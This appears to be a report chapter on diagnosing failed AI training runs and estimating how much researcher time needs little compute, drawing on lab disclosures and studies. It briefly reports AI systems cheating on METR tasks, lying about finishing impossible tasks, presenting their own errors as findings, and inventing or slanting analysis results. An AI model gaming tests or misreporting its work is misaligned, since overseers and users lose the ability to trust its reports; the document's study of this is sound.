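Suppose a run has crashed, and there is a 60% chance that a machine failed, a 30% chance that a recent code change is at fault and a 10% chance that a data file is damaged. Testing the machines takes 16 GPU-hours, undoing the code change and running a few steps takes 2, and checking the file takes 0.1. Checking the causes from most to least likely takes an average of 16 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 16.8 GPU-hours. The reverse order takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.5. Reading the log takes no GPU time, so it comes before these tests.

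### Crashes

When one machine in a large job fails, the others wait for it and eventually report errors of their own. The log may then contain thousands of messages with a single cause, so the researcher should sort them by time and start with the earliest. The next step is to list what has changed since the last job that worked.

In 2024, Meta reported that its Llama 3 405B training job stopped 466 times during 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and 13% to software bugs. Automation handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

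At a rate of about one unexpected stop per 50,000 GPU-hours, a job on eight GPUs would stop about once in nine months. Hardware is therefore an unlikely cause when a small job crashes on its first day, and the researcher should check the code first. When a job on thousands of GPUs crashes, it makes more sense to replace the machine that reported the first error and restart.

The number of affected jobs also helps narrow down the cause. Machines mostly fail independently, so when an upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of jobs, a shared cause was far more likely than many separate hardware faults. With little guidance beyond access to the cluster, Claude traced the crashes to a debugging flag. Anthropic chose this case as an example of success, so Claude may usually save less time than it did there.

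Claude tested the settings one by one, but testing half of them together is quicker when there are many. If exactly one of 32 changed settings is at fault, restoring 16 of them shows which half contains it, and halving the remaining settings each time finds it in five runs. Testing them one by one would take about 16 runs on average. The faster method can mislead if the crash depends on two settings together.

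### Unstable training

An unstable run keeps going, but its loss jumps or grows without limit. The log should show the loss, the learning rate and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). If the gradient norm grows steadily before the loss jumps, the learning rate may be too high. If it doesn't, an unusual batch of data or a hardware error is more likely.

When the loss jumps during a run, the first test is to replay the same steps unchanged from a checkpoint saved before the jump. If the loss jumps again, the researcher can replay them without the data just before the jump, then with the data restored and a lower learning rate. These replays need the full-size model, but a few hundred steps are often enough. They also need the optimizer's saved state and the data order, which many projects don't keep.

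Data may be sound even if skipping it removes a jump in the loss. In a 2022 paper, Google reported that the loss jumped about 20 times while it was training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. For each jump, its engineers restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the loss did not jump again at that point. But the loss also didn't jump when they trained on the same batches from an earlier checkpoint. The jumps apparently required both that data and a particular state of the model, so it would have been a mistake to filter the data out as bad.

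### Silent errors

Loss curves are a poor guide to silent errors. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example in which the loss and gradient norm of a faulty program stayed close to those of a correct one for many steps. The intermediate values inside the model are better evidence. The TTrace tool compares these values between the suspect program and a reference program, and the first place they differ shows the researcher where to look. Researchers can make this comparison before the real training starts, so they don't need a full run to find the fault.

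The comparison must allow for rounding. Much training uses bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits, so rounding can change a single value by up to 0.4%. These errors can build up from layer to layer. TTrace therefore sets its thresholds from a mathematical bound on the rounding errors. A simpler test is to repeat the comparison in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about 65,000 but usually leaves the effect of a bug about the same.

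A team trying a new method may have no reference program. TrainCheck, a 2025 tool, instead uses invariants, which are statements that should hold throughout a correct run. For example, GPUs with copies of the same weights should keep those copies identical. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), TrainCheck infers training invariants automatically and checks them while the job runs.

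TrainCheck's developers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and the tool detected 18 of them within one training step. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 70% to 97%. The rate may be lower for errors nobody has noticed yet, since the test could include only known ones.

Early detection is particularly valuable for silent errors because every step after the error is wasted. In the earlier example of a $2.2 million run, an alert at the first step would save almost all of the money, while an alert halfway through would save half.

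Once a team knows that an error exists, it has to find which layer of software caused it. The fault may be in the researcher's own program, in a library, or in the compiler that turns the program into faster code for the chip. *Demystifying the Silence* notes that earlier studies concentrated on programs and libraries and neglected compilers. The researcher can check the compiler quickly by running a few steps with it switched off. If the difference from the reference disappears, the compiler is the most likely cause. If it remains, the researcher can replace library functions one by one with slower, simpler versions. Each test takes minutes with a small model.

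### Faulty measurement

A surprising score may come from the evaluation instead of the model. A good first step is to read some of the model's answers, which may show that the scoring program rejected correct answers or that a length limit cut answers off. The researcher can then check the evaluation's settings and rescore the saved answers without running the model again. If the cause is still unclear, she can run the same evaluation code on a released model. Retraining makes sense only after that model gets its usual score.

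Even published results can contain such faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, appeared on September 3 with incorrect values for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. OpenAI corrected them on September 22 and attributed the error to a misconfigured evaluation. OpenAI also reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration issue.

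Unexpectedly good scores need the same checks. The evaluator METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. OpenAI notes that the result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, and that METR did not consider it robust.

### How well AI systems find real faults

OpenAI has built two tests from problems that its own staff had to solve.

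| | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 41 bugs in research experiments | 20 research and engineering bottlenecks |
| Original human effort | Hours to days for an experienced researcher | More than a day for a team |
| Reported score | 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, April 2026 |
| Status | Still in use in September 2026 | Retired by July 2026 |

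OpenAI-Proof Q&A, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), tests whether a model can diagnose problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some of these problems had affected the outcome of large training runs. They included unexplained drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. The model received the code and the records of the affected runs, and had to identify and explain the cause. Its score was the share of problems it got right on a single attempt.

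GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.8% of the test's problems, the best result of the three models that OpenAI compared in April 2026. OpenAI then dropped the test, partly because a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Those problems account for some of the failures but probably not most of them. Even if half the problems were unsolvable, the model would have solved only 11.6% of the rest.

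Models do much better on the debugging evaluation. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer. In that analysis, the model passed if its help would have let the researcher continue, even if it only partly explained the bug.

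The two tests are consistent because one includes bugs that a researcher fixed within hours, while the other was limited to problems that had held up a whole team. The best score on the harder test also came from an older model. GPT-6 Astra was still below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the company has described as the level of a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

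Anthropic reports similar progress in daily use. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which include the crash investigation, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model counted a task as successful if the agent had clearly finished it without needing corrections.

A model may also report a repair that it has not made. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. An engineer can test a proposed fix by removing it, which should bring the fault back, and then restoring it, which should make the fault disappear again.

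### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic also tested Claude models' judgment during investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly. It took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a step that turned out to be a detour. The models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, chose between the proposal and the researcher's actual step. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposals in 51% of comparisons and those of Mythos Preview, the best model, in 64%.

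Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well in 80% of them and appear much better. If we look only at moments when the model chose badly, the researcher will appear much better.

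Anthropic did run such a reverse test, on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If these two sets represented all moments in an investigation, and a share s of them were detours, the model would win

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

of all comparisons. This reaches 50% only if 68% of the moments are detours. If one in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24%. Real sessions also contain many ordinary steps that belong in neither set, so this is only a rough guide.

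The test is better evidence of progress between models, since all of them were given the same selected moments. It also suggests that a second opinion from an AI is most valuable when an investigation has stalled, because the researcher is then more likely to be on a detour.

### How much compute better diagnosis can save

Suppose a laboratory has compute C and wastes a share w of it on crashed, repeated or invalid runs. Its useful compute is (1 − w)C. Perfect and immediate diagnosis would raise this to C, so it would multiply useful compute by at most

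C / ((1 − w)C) = 1/(1 − w)

If diagnosis prevents only a share f of the waste, the factor is 1 + fw/(1 − w).

| Share of compute wasted | Ceiling with perfect diagnosis | Gain if diagnosis prevents half the waste |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 |

If 20% of compute is wasted, debugging can increase useful compute by at most 25%, however many humans or AIs do it. The gains also shrink as waste falls. Cutting waste from 20% to 10% increases useful compute by 12.5%, but cutting it from 10% to 5% increases it by only 5.6%.

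Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time in its 54-day period went to useful training, so eliminating interruptions would have increased useful training time by at most 11%. Each interruption must have wasted less than 17 minutes on average. More labor spent on crashes would therefore gain little in a well-run large job, though Meta's figure doesn't cover silent errors or small experiments, where code changes more often.

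Forethought's interviewees guessed at the speedup from bug-free experiments, and their guesses imply a much wider range. If the speedup came entirely from avoiding wasted compute, bugs would be wasting about 5% to 80% of compute. These shares are probably too high, because some of the speedup would come from saving researchers' time.

The ceiling covers only compute, not the time people lose waiting for a broken run or the harm from publishing a wrong conclusion. Diagnosis can also be worthwhile outside research runs. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, so without Claude the company would probably have left many of these faults unfixed.

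### When the fault appears only at scale

Much diagnosis requires only reading, short tests or a small model. But some faults depend on the size of the job, such as problems with communication among thousands of GPUs, a memory limit that only the full model reaches, or a rare timing error. Finding the cause of such a fault and confirming the fix can each take substantial experiment compute.

Take a timing error that crashes a job once per 50,000 GPU-hours on average. Reproducing it once takes about 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 at $2 an hour. If the engineers' fix doesn't work, a test of T GPU-hours will still finish without a crash with probability

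e^(−T/50,000)

Reducing that probability to 5% requires about 150,000 GPU-hours, which cost $300,000. The test would take about nine hours on 16,384 GPUs and more than two years on eight. More engineers could suggest explanations and read the code in parallel, but they would have to share the same GPUs to test their proposed fixes.

Teams can sometimes avoid repeating the whole run. If a fault always appears at step 80,000 and the team has a sound checkpoint from step 79,000, each replay takes about 1% of the compute used so far. This doesn't work for an error that has gradually damaged the weights since the start, because every late checkpoint contains the damage. For rare crashes, the team can include the fix in a large run it has already planned and watch whether the crash returns. This test needs almost no extra compute, but the team has to wait for the next run and accept the risk that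 the fix fails.

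## How much of researchers' time goes to tasks that need little compute

Debugging, reading and analysis take up much of a researcher's week and use little experiment compute. This doesn't show that most AI research could continue without new runs, because many of a researcher's hours go into preparing experiments that need compute. Interviews, surveys and company records also give only a rough picture of how researchers spend their time.

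### Interviews with eight researchers

In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments (which included writing and debugging code), running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and both remained central to their work as they became more senior. Six also stressed planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these took much less time.

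The few percentages available are individuals' guesses. One participant put debugging at "probably like 70%" of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another said that a model that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, and mentioned spending at least a month on variants of a single technique. A third thought such a model would save only hours or days in a project of several months.

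The participants broadly agreed that coding took longer than forming hypotheses, which is fairly good evidence that it did. The interviews are poor evidence of how much longer, because nobody timed the work and planning is hard to count when it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. The interviews also predate the AI agents that now write most code at some companies. In his full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen calls measuring the time spent on each task a natural next step.

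### An estimate that assumes half the time was coding

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, needed a figure for coding time in July 2026, when he estimated how much AI had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Since coding is only part of research, he used a standard formula from economics:

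research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI tools. If the amount of code grows 8-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^β. If β is 50%, that factor is √8, or about 2.8.

The 50% is an assumption, which Kwa describes as roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. The result depends heavily on it, and he says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

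| Share of time spent coding before AI | Growth in output per researcher |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5-fold |
| 33% | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 70% | 4.3-fold |

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled output per researcher. In this formula, that is true only if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time.

He did vary another assumption, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code adds less value. But researchers would then have moved time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding even more for them to produce 8 times the code, and they have more time for everything else. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that coding became 23 times as fast and now takes 17% of researchers'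 time, while an elasticity of 2 implies that it became about 5 times as fast and takes 83%. A record of how researchers spend their time today would show which elasticity is closer to the truth.

The amount of code is uncertain too. Anthropic says that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job, roughly 1.83 times as many by Kwa's estimate. Correcting for this would reduce the growth in code to 4.4-fold and the growth in output to about 2.1-fold. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that much of the code may also have very little value, in which case useful code grew only about 2.5-fold and output 1.6-fold. The count also probably misses many scripts that researchers write for a single experiment, because it covers only merged code.

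β counts both a script that reads old logs and the code for a new training run as coding, so even a precise value of β would not give the share of work that needs little compute.

### Why surveys are unreliable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast. The medians for three questions about the value of the work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

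The survey also asked how people divided their working time, but METR lacked the capacity to analyze the answers. The answers may not be very accurate, because when METR checked all the responses for signs of poor quality, by far the most common problem was that even the lowest figures a person gave for their time added up to at least 150%. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

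People misjudge the effect of AI on their time even when they have just done the work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In the 2026 survey, seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

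Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The wording of a survey can also influence the answers. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems:

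- The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer.
- The survey told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a label above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked these five, and nobody else, to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

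One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but the survey gave little support for that conclusion.

A survey of working hours could fail in the same ways as the survey of ability. If the lowest option for time spent on work that needs little compute were "less than half", readers could not tell from the results whether the true figure was 5% or 45%. Employees might also favor the answer they thought their company wanted, especially if their answers could affect how much compute their team received.

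### What company records measure

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems, but the records companies have published mostly measure what AI does, not how people spend their hours. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 research tasks. The scale rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, AI leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

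The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

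This is better evidence than a poll because it starts from records of particular tasks, though a Claude model judged how much of the work Claude had done. It still can't show how much of researchers' time goes to tasks that need little compute, because a task led by AI may take a person minutes instead of days, and it may be either a reanalysis or a new training run.

OpenAI compared the running time of its agents with the working time of its researchers. By mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Before June, the ratio had been below 1. The ratio measures running time, not output, though Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same bug, they add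 ten hours to the total even if only one of them fixes it.

AI use was also very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 of AI inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth each used over $7,000, so the average may reflect the habits of a fairly small group.

OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so the agents did not simply replace experiments with work that needs little compute. Much of their time probably went into preparing more runs.

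### One working week, four answers

The share of researchers' time spent on work that needs little compute depends greatly on how that work is defined, as a hypothetical 40-hour week shows. The week includes 20 hours of coding, based on Kwa's assumption, and 14 of those hours go to debugging, based on a guess by one of Owen's participants. The other hours are made up.

| Activity | Hours | Relation to new runs |
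|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and reanalyzing old results | 5 | Independent of them |
| Meetings and writing about finished work | 5 | Independent of them |
| Planning experiments | 3 | Preparing them |
| Writing code for experiments | 6 | Preparing them |
| Checking and debugging that code | 14 | Preparing them |
| Watching runs and waiting for results | 7 | Waiting for them |

Of the 40 hours in the week, 10 go to work that doesn't depend on new runs, 23 to preparing new runs and 7 to waiting. The time spent on tasks that need little compute could therefore be put at 10 hours or 33, depending on whether preparation counts.

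| What counts as compute-light | Hours | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Only research that needs no new runs | 5 | 12.5% |
| All work that is independent of new runs | 10 | 25% |
| The same, plus checking and debugging | 24 | 60% |
| Everything except watching and waiting | 33 | 82.5% |

The last definition is too broad because it includes writing experiment code. The third is closest to the sense used so far, though some debugging may require repeating long runs. If those reruns take up half of the debugging time, the total for tasks that need little compute falls from 24 hours to 17, or 42.5% of the week.

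Waiting is also hard to classify. A researcher who reads papers while a run finishes could record that time as either reading or waiting. If she reads for 4 of the 7 hours she spends waiting and records them as reading, the share of work that doesn't depend on new runs rises from 25% to 35%. But she may be reading only because she has no results to work on yet, so the higher share could reflect a shortage of compute rather than more useful work that doesn't need it.

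AI can change the share of a researcher's time that goes to work needing little compute without changing the amount of that work. Suppose it cuts the 20 hours of coding to 4 and everything else stays the same. The researcher now finishes in 24 hours, and the same 10 hours of work that doesn't depend on new runs make up 42% of her time instead of 25%.

### Why hours are not value

Even an exact count of the hours researchers spend on tasks that need little compute would not measure how much that work contributes to research. In the earlier code review example, a four-hour human review had an expected net saving of $3.75 on a small run and $55,000 on a large one, but a time diary would record four hours for each.

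In the invented week, 10 of the 40 hours, or 25%, go to work that doesn't depend on new runs. If each of those hours is worth half as much as an average hour of the other work, they produce 5/(5 + 30), or 14%, of the week's value. If each is worth three times as much, they produce 30/(30 + 30), or 50%.

Kwa's formula uses time shares as weights on the assumption that researchers divide their time optimally. The last hour of coding then adds as much value as the last hour of any other activity, since otherwise researchers would shift time between them. Kwa calls this assumption somewhat dubious, partly because people may write code with AI for fun. Even if it holds, only the last hours of each activity are equal in value. One hour spent choosing the right experiment may keep the next 39 from being wasted, while a second hour on the same choice may add nothing.

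AI makes hours an even worse guide to value, because people take on tasks that used to be too slow to bother with. If a task that once took 25 hours now takes one, it is worth doing if it is as valuable as one hour of other work, which is 4% of the value it needed before. Kwa's examples of barely useful work at METR include building a viewer for the links between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. METR gives a similar explanation for why people in its survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

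Compute-light work may be especially prone to this problem. A new training run uses GPUs that other people want, so somebody usually has to justify it. An AI agent can reanalyze old data at any time for the price of its tokens. A lab could therefore have its people and agents spend far more hours on reanalysis and learn little more.

The hours researchers spent on a task also don't show how much more of that work is available. Debugging took 14 hours in the invented week because there was new experiment code to debug. If the laboratory had ten times as many researchers but could not run more experiments, it would not have ten times as much code worth debugging.

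### A proposal to track researchers' time

None of the interviews, polls and usage figures above directly recorded how researchers spend their hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies do this, as one of 14 measures of how far AI has automated research. An AI system would look at a researcher's screen and classify the activity. The suggested categories include writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analyzing results, reading papers, and meetings, with separate categories for instructing AI and reviewing its work. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track how these change.

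This would remove the need to rely on memory, but the software had not yet been written when the proposal appeared, and employees may object to a program that monitors their screens. It would also miss the time people spend thinking away from a computer. Chan and colleagues also note that time is an imperfect guide to the quality of work, and that the shares could change simply because a company changed its priorities.

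To account for compute, the categories would need a second label for whether the work would still be useful if no new run could start. A company could assign some of these labels automatically by checking whether the files open on a researcher's screen were later part of a job on its GPUs. The same job records would show how long each run waited to start.

Companies have begun to report how their researchers spend their time, as OpenAI did in a section of its second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026. But outsiders depend on what companies choose to release, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes these releases as patchy. Even outsiders with good access can't always share what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but redacted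 most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Detailed time records could be sensitive for the same reason, because they would show which research a company thinks is worth its researchers' time. An average across several companies would reveal less about each one and would still be far better evidence than a guess of 50%.

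## When many analysts study the same runs

Time records can measure how long researchers spend on reanalysis, but not how much one more researcher would add. Logs are easy to copy, so any number of people or AI agents can study the same one at once without using more experiment compute. But the hundredth analyst adds less than the first, because analysts repeat each other's work, mistake chance patterns in the shared data for real effects, and eventually run out of new things to learn from it.

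### Duplicated work

Suppose a set of runs can answer M equally good questions, and each of n analysts picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. The chance that nobody picks a particular question is (1 − 1/M)^n, so the expected number of questions answered is

M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^n)

The table gives the results for 100 questions.

| Analysts | Questions answered, random choice | Questions answered, assigned | Chance that the last analyst to choose at random picks a new question |
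|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 100 | 0.004% |

Assigning questions helps most when there are about as many analysts as questions. If analysts instead choose at random from 100 questions, ten analysts will rarely overlap, and a thousand will cover nearly every question. With a thousand, assignment mainly evens out the checking by giving every question ten analysts. Under random choice, most questions would get between 4 and 17.

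In practice, some questions attract more analysts than others, which makes duplication worse. If ten of the 100 questions are obvious and attract 80% of the analysts, 100 analysts answer only about 28 different questions. AI agents may also concentrate on the same questions. Agent Laboratory, a research system described earlier, usually picked the first four benchmarks on its list, and a hundred copies that did the same would mostly carry out the same study.

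### What the runs can't show

A duplicate analysis has some value, because averaging several analyses reduces the effect of any one analyst's choices. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. If s is the standard error due to the limited data and v is the spread due to analysts' independent choices, the average of n analyses has a standard error of

√(s² + v²/n)

In the Chinchilla refit, the standard error of the exponent a was 0.018. If analysts' choices added a spread of the same size, one analysis would have a total error of 0.025, the average of ten would have 0.019, and the average of a hundred would have 0.018. After ten analysts, only new runs would reduce the error much. No analyst can estimate the effect of a setting that never varied in the runs, or that always changed together with another.

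### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose a log of 200 runs records 100 minor settings, none of which affects the loss. If 100 analysts each test a different setting at the usual 5% significance level, about five will find a false effect. A colleague who repeats their analyses on the same runs will find the same effects, because the chance patterns are in the data. Agreement among analysts of one dataset is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among separate sets of runs.

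The risk grows when analysts use earlier results to decide what to try next. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) with 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected variables that correlated with the labels in both a training set and a holdout set, then measured accuracy on the same holdout set. With 500 variables, the measured accuracy was about 63%. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that repeated use of a dataset can cause such overfitting even when each step looks sound.

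Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the analyst can query the holdout set only through a program. The program compares the analyst's result on the open data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the open result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit on such answers. In the simulation, this kept the measured accuracy near the true 50%.

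The method needs a large holdout set, and the one in the paper had 10,000 examples. With 50 held-out training runs, chance error is about 14 times as large, and the added noise would hide most effects a laboratory cares about.

Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than many researchers feared. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Models that had gained accuracy on the old images gained at least as much on the new ones, which would be unlikely if the gains came from fitting the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly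 harder.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They studied over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one test set, but scores on a second, hidden set decided the winner. They compared the two sets of scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Neither result carries over easily to training logs. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so chance moves an accuracy score by only about 0.2 points. A log may cover only 50 or 500 runs, many of them from the same model family. A Kaggle entrant also sees one score per attempt and can't change the question, while someone analyzing a log can choose the question after seeing every number.

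### Different conclusions from the same data

Analysts can also disagree when they all answer the same question. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among honest experts.

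Analysts' results should vary less for a planned sweep, because the experimenter chose the settings and analysts have less reason to argue about which background factors to adjust for. Pooled public runs are more like the soccer data. Even the Chinchilla runs, which came from one laboratory, give very different ratios of tokens to parameters depending on whether the five outliers are included. The soccer study can't show how often analysts would reach different results from training logs. It also can't show which of its own teams was right, since nobody knows the true effect.

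Two studies from 2026 used AI agents as the analysts. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer data, with four models and five sets of instructions. An AI auditor rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. Among the rest, conclusions still differed on whether the hypothesis was true, and some estimates had opposite signs.

Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to hunt for significant results. The share that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

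Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough to change the results AI agents reported from the same data. They gave each agent a short paragraph of opinion, such as one for or against immigration, and asked it to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same average results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration data to remove any real effect.

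This long search may explain the contrast between the two studies, because it gave the agents many results to choose from. For human analysts, Bertran and colleagues cite evidence that prior beliefs had little association with results, while Miao and colleagues cite 42 teams whose findings on immigration tended to match their views.

A reader of the final reports would probably not notice the problem. Of 160 reports in Miao and colleagues' study, 86% passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of expert reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A researcher who hopes her new optimizer works could get a hundred respectable analyses of old logs for $168 and report the most favorable one. Even a single agent might give her a biased answer if it knows what she hopes for.

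### Are AI analysts more alike than human ones?

AI analysts vary a lot in how they carry out an analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between repeated runs of one model with identical settings. Bertran and colleagues say their agents reproduced the kind of spread found among human teams, but warn that models may share blind spots from their training data.

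AI analysts may be more alike than human analysts in the questions they ask and the findings they overlook. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them less reliable reviewers. Hong did not test whether models' ideas vary less than people's, but a hundred agents with these habits would probably concentrate on familiar questions and miss the same surprising findings.

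*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low and 22% of the runs returned no answer as a result. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was testing. If a shared log contains a flaw like this, many copies of one agent could all report it as a discovery.

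Agents also give up on good questions. In two runs described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, then abandoned them because of results from poor or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-call budget unspent. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that adding agents won't necessarily spread the work over more ambitious questions.

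Similarity sharply limits the value of numbers. If every pair of analysts has errors with correlation ρ, then n analysts are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred analysts are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred are worth 17. None of these studies measured the correlation for training logs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers, which should lower it.

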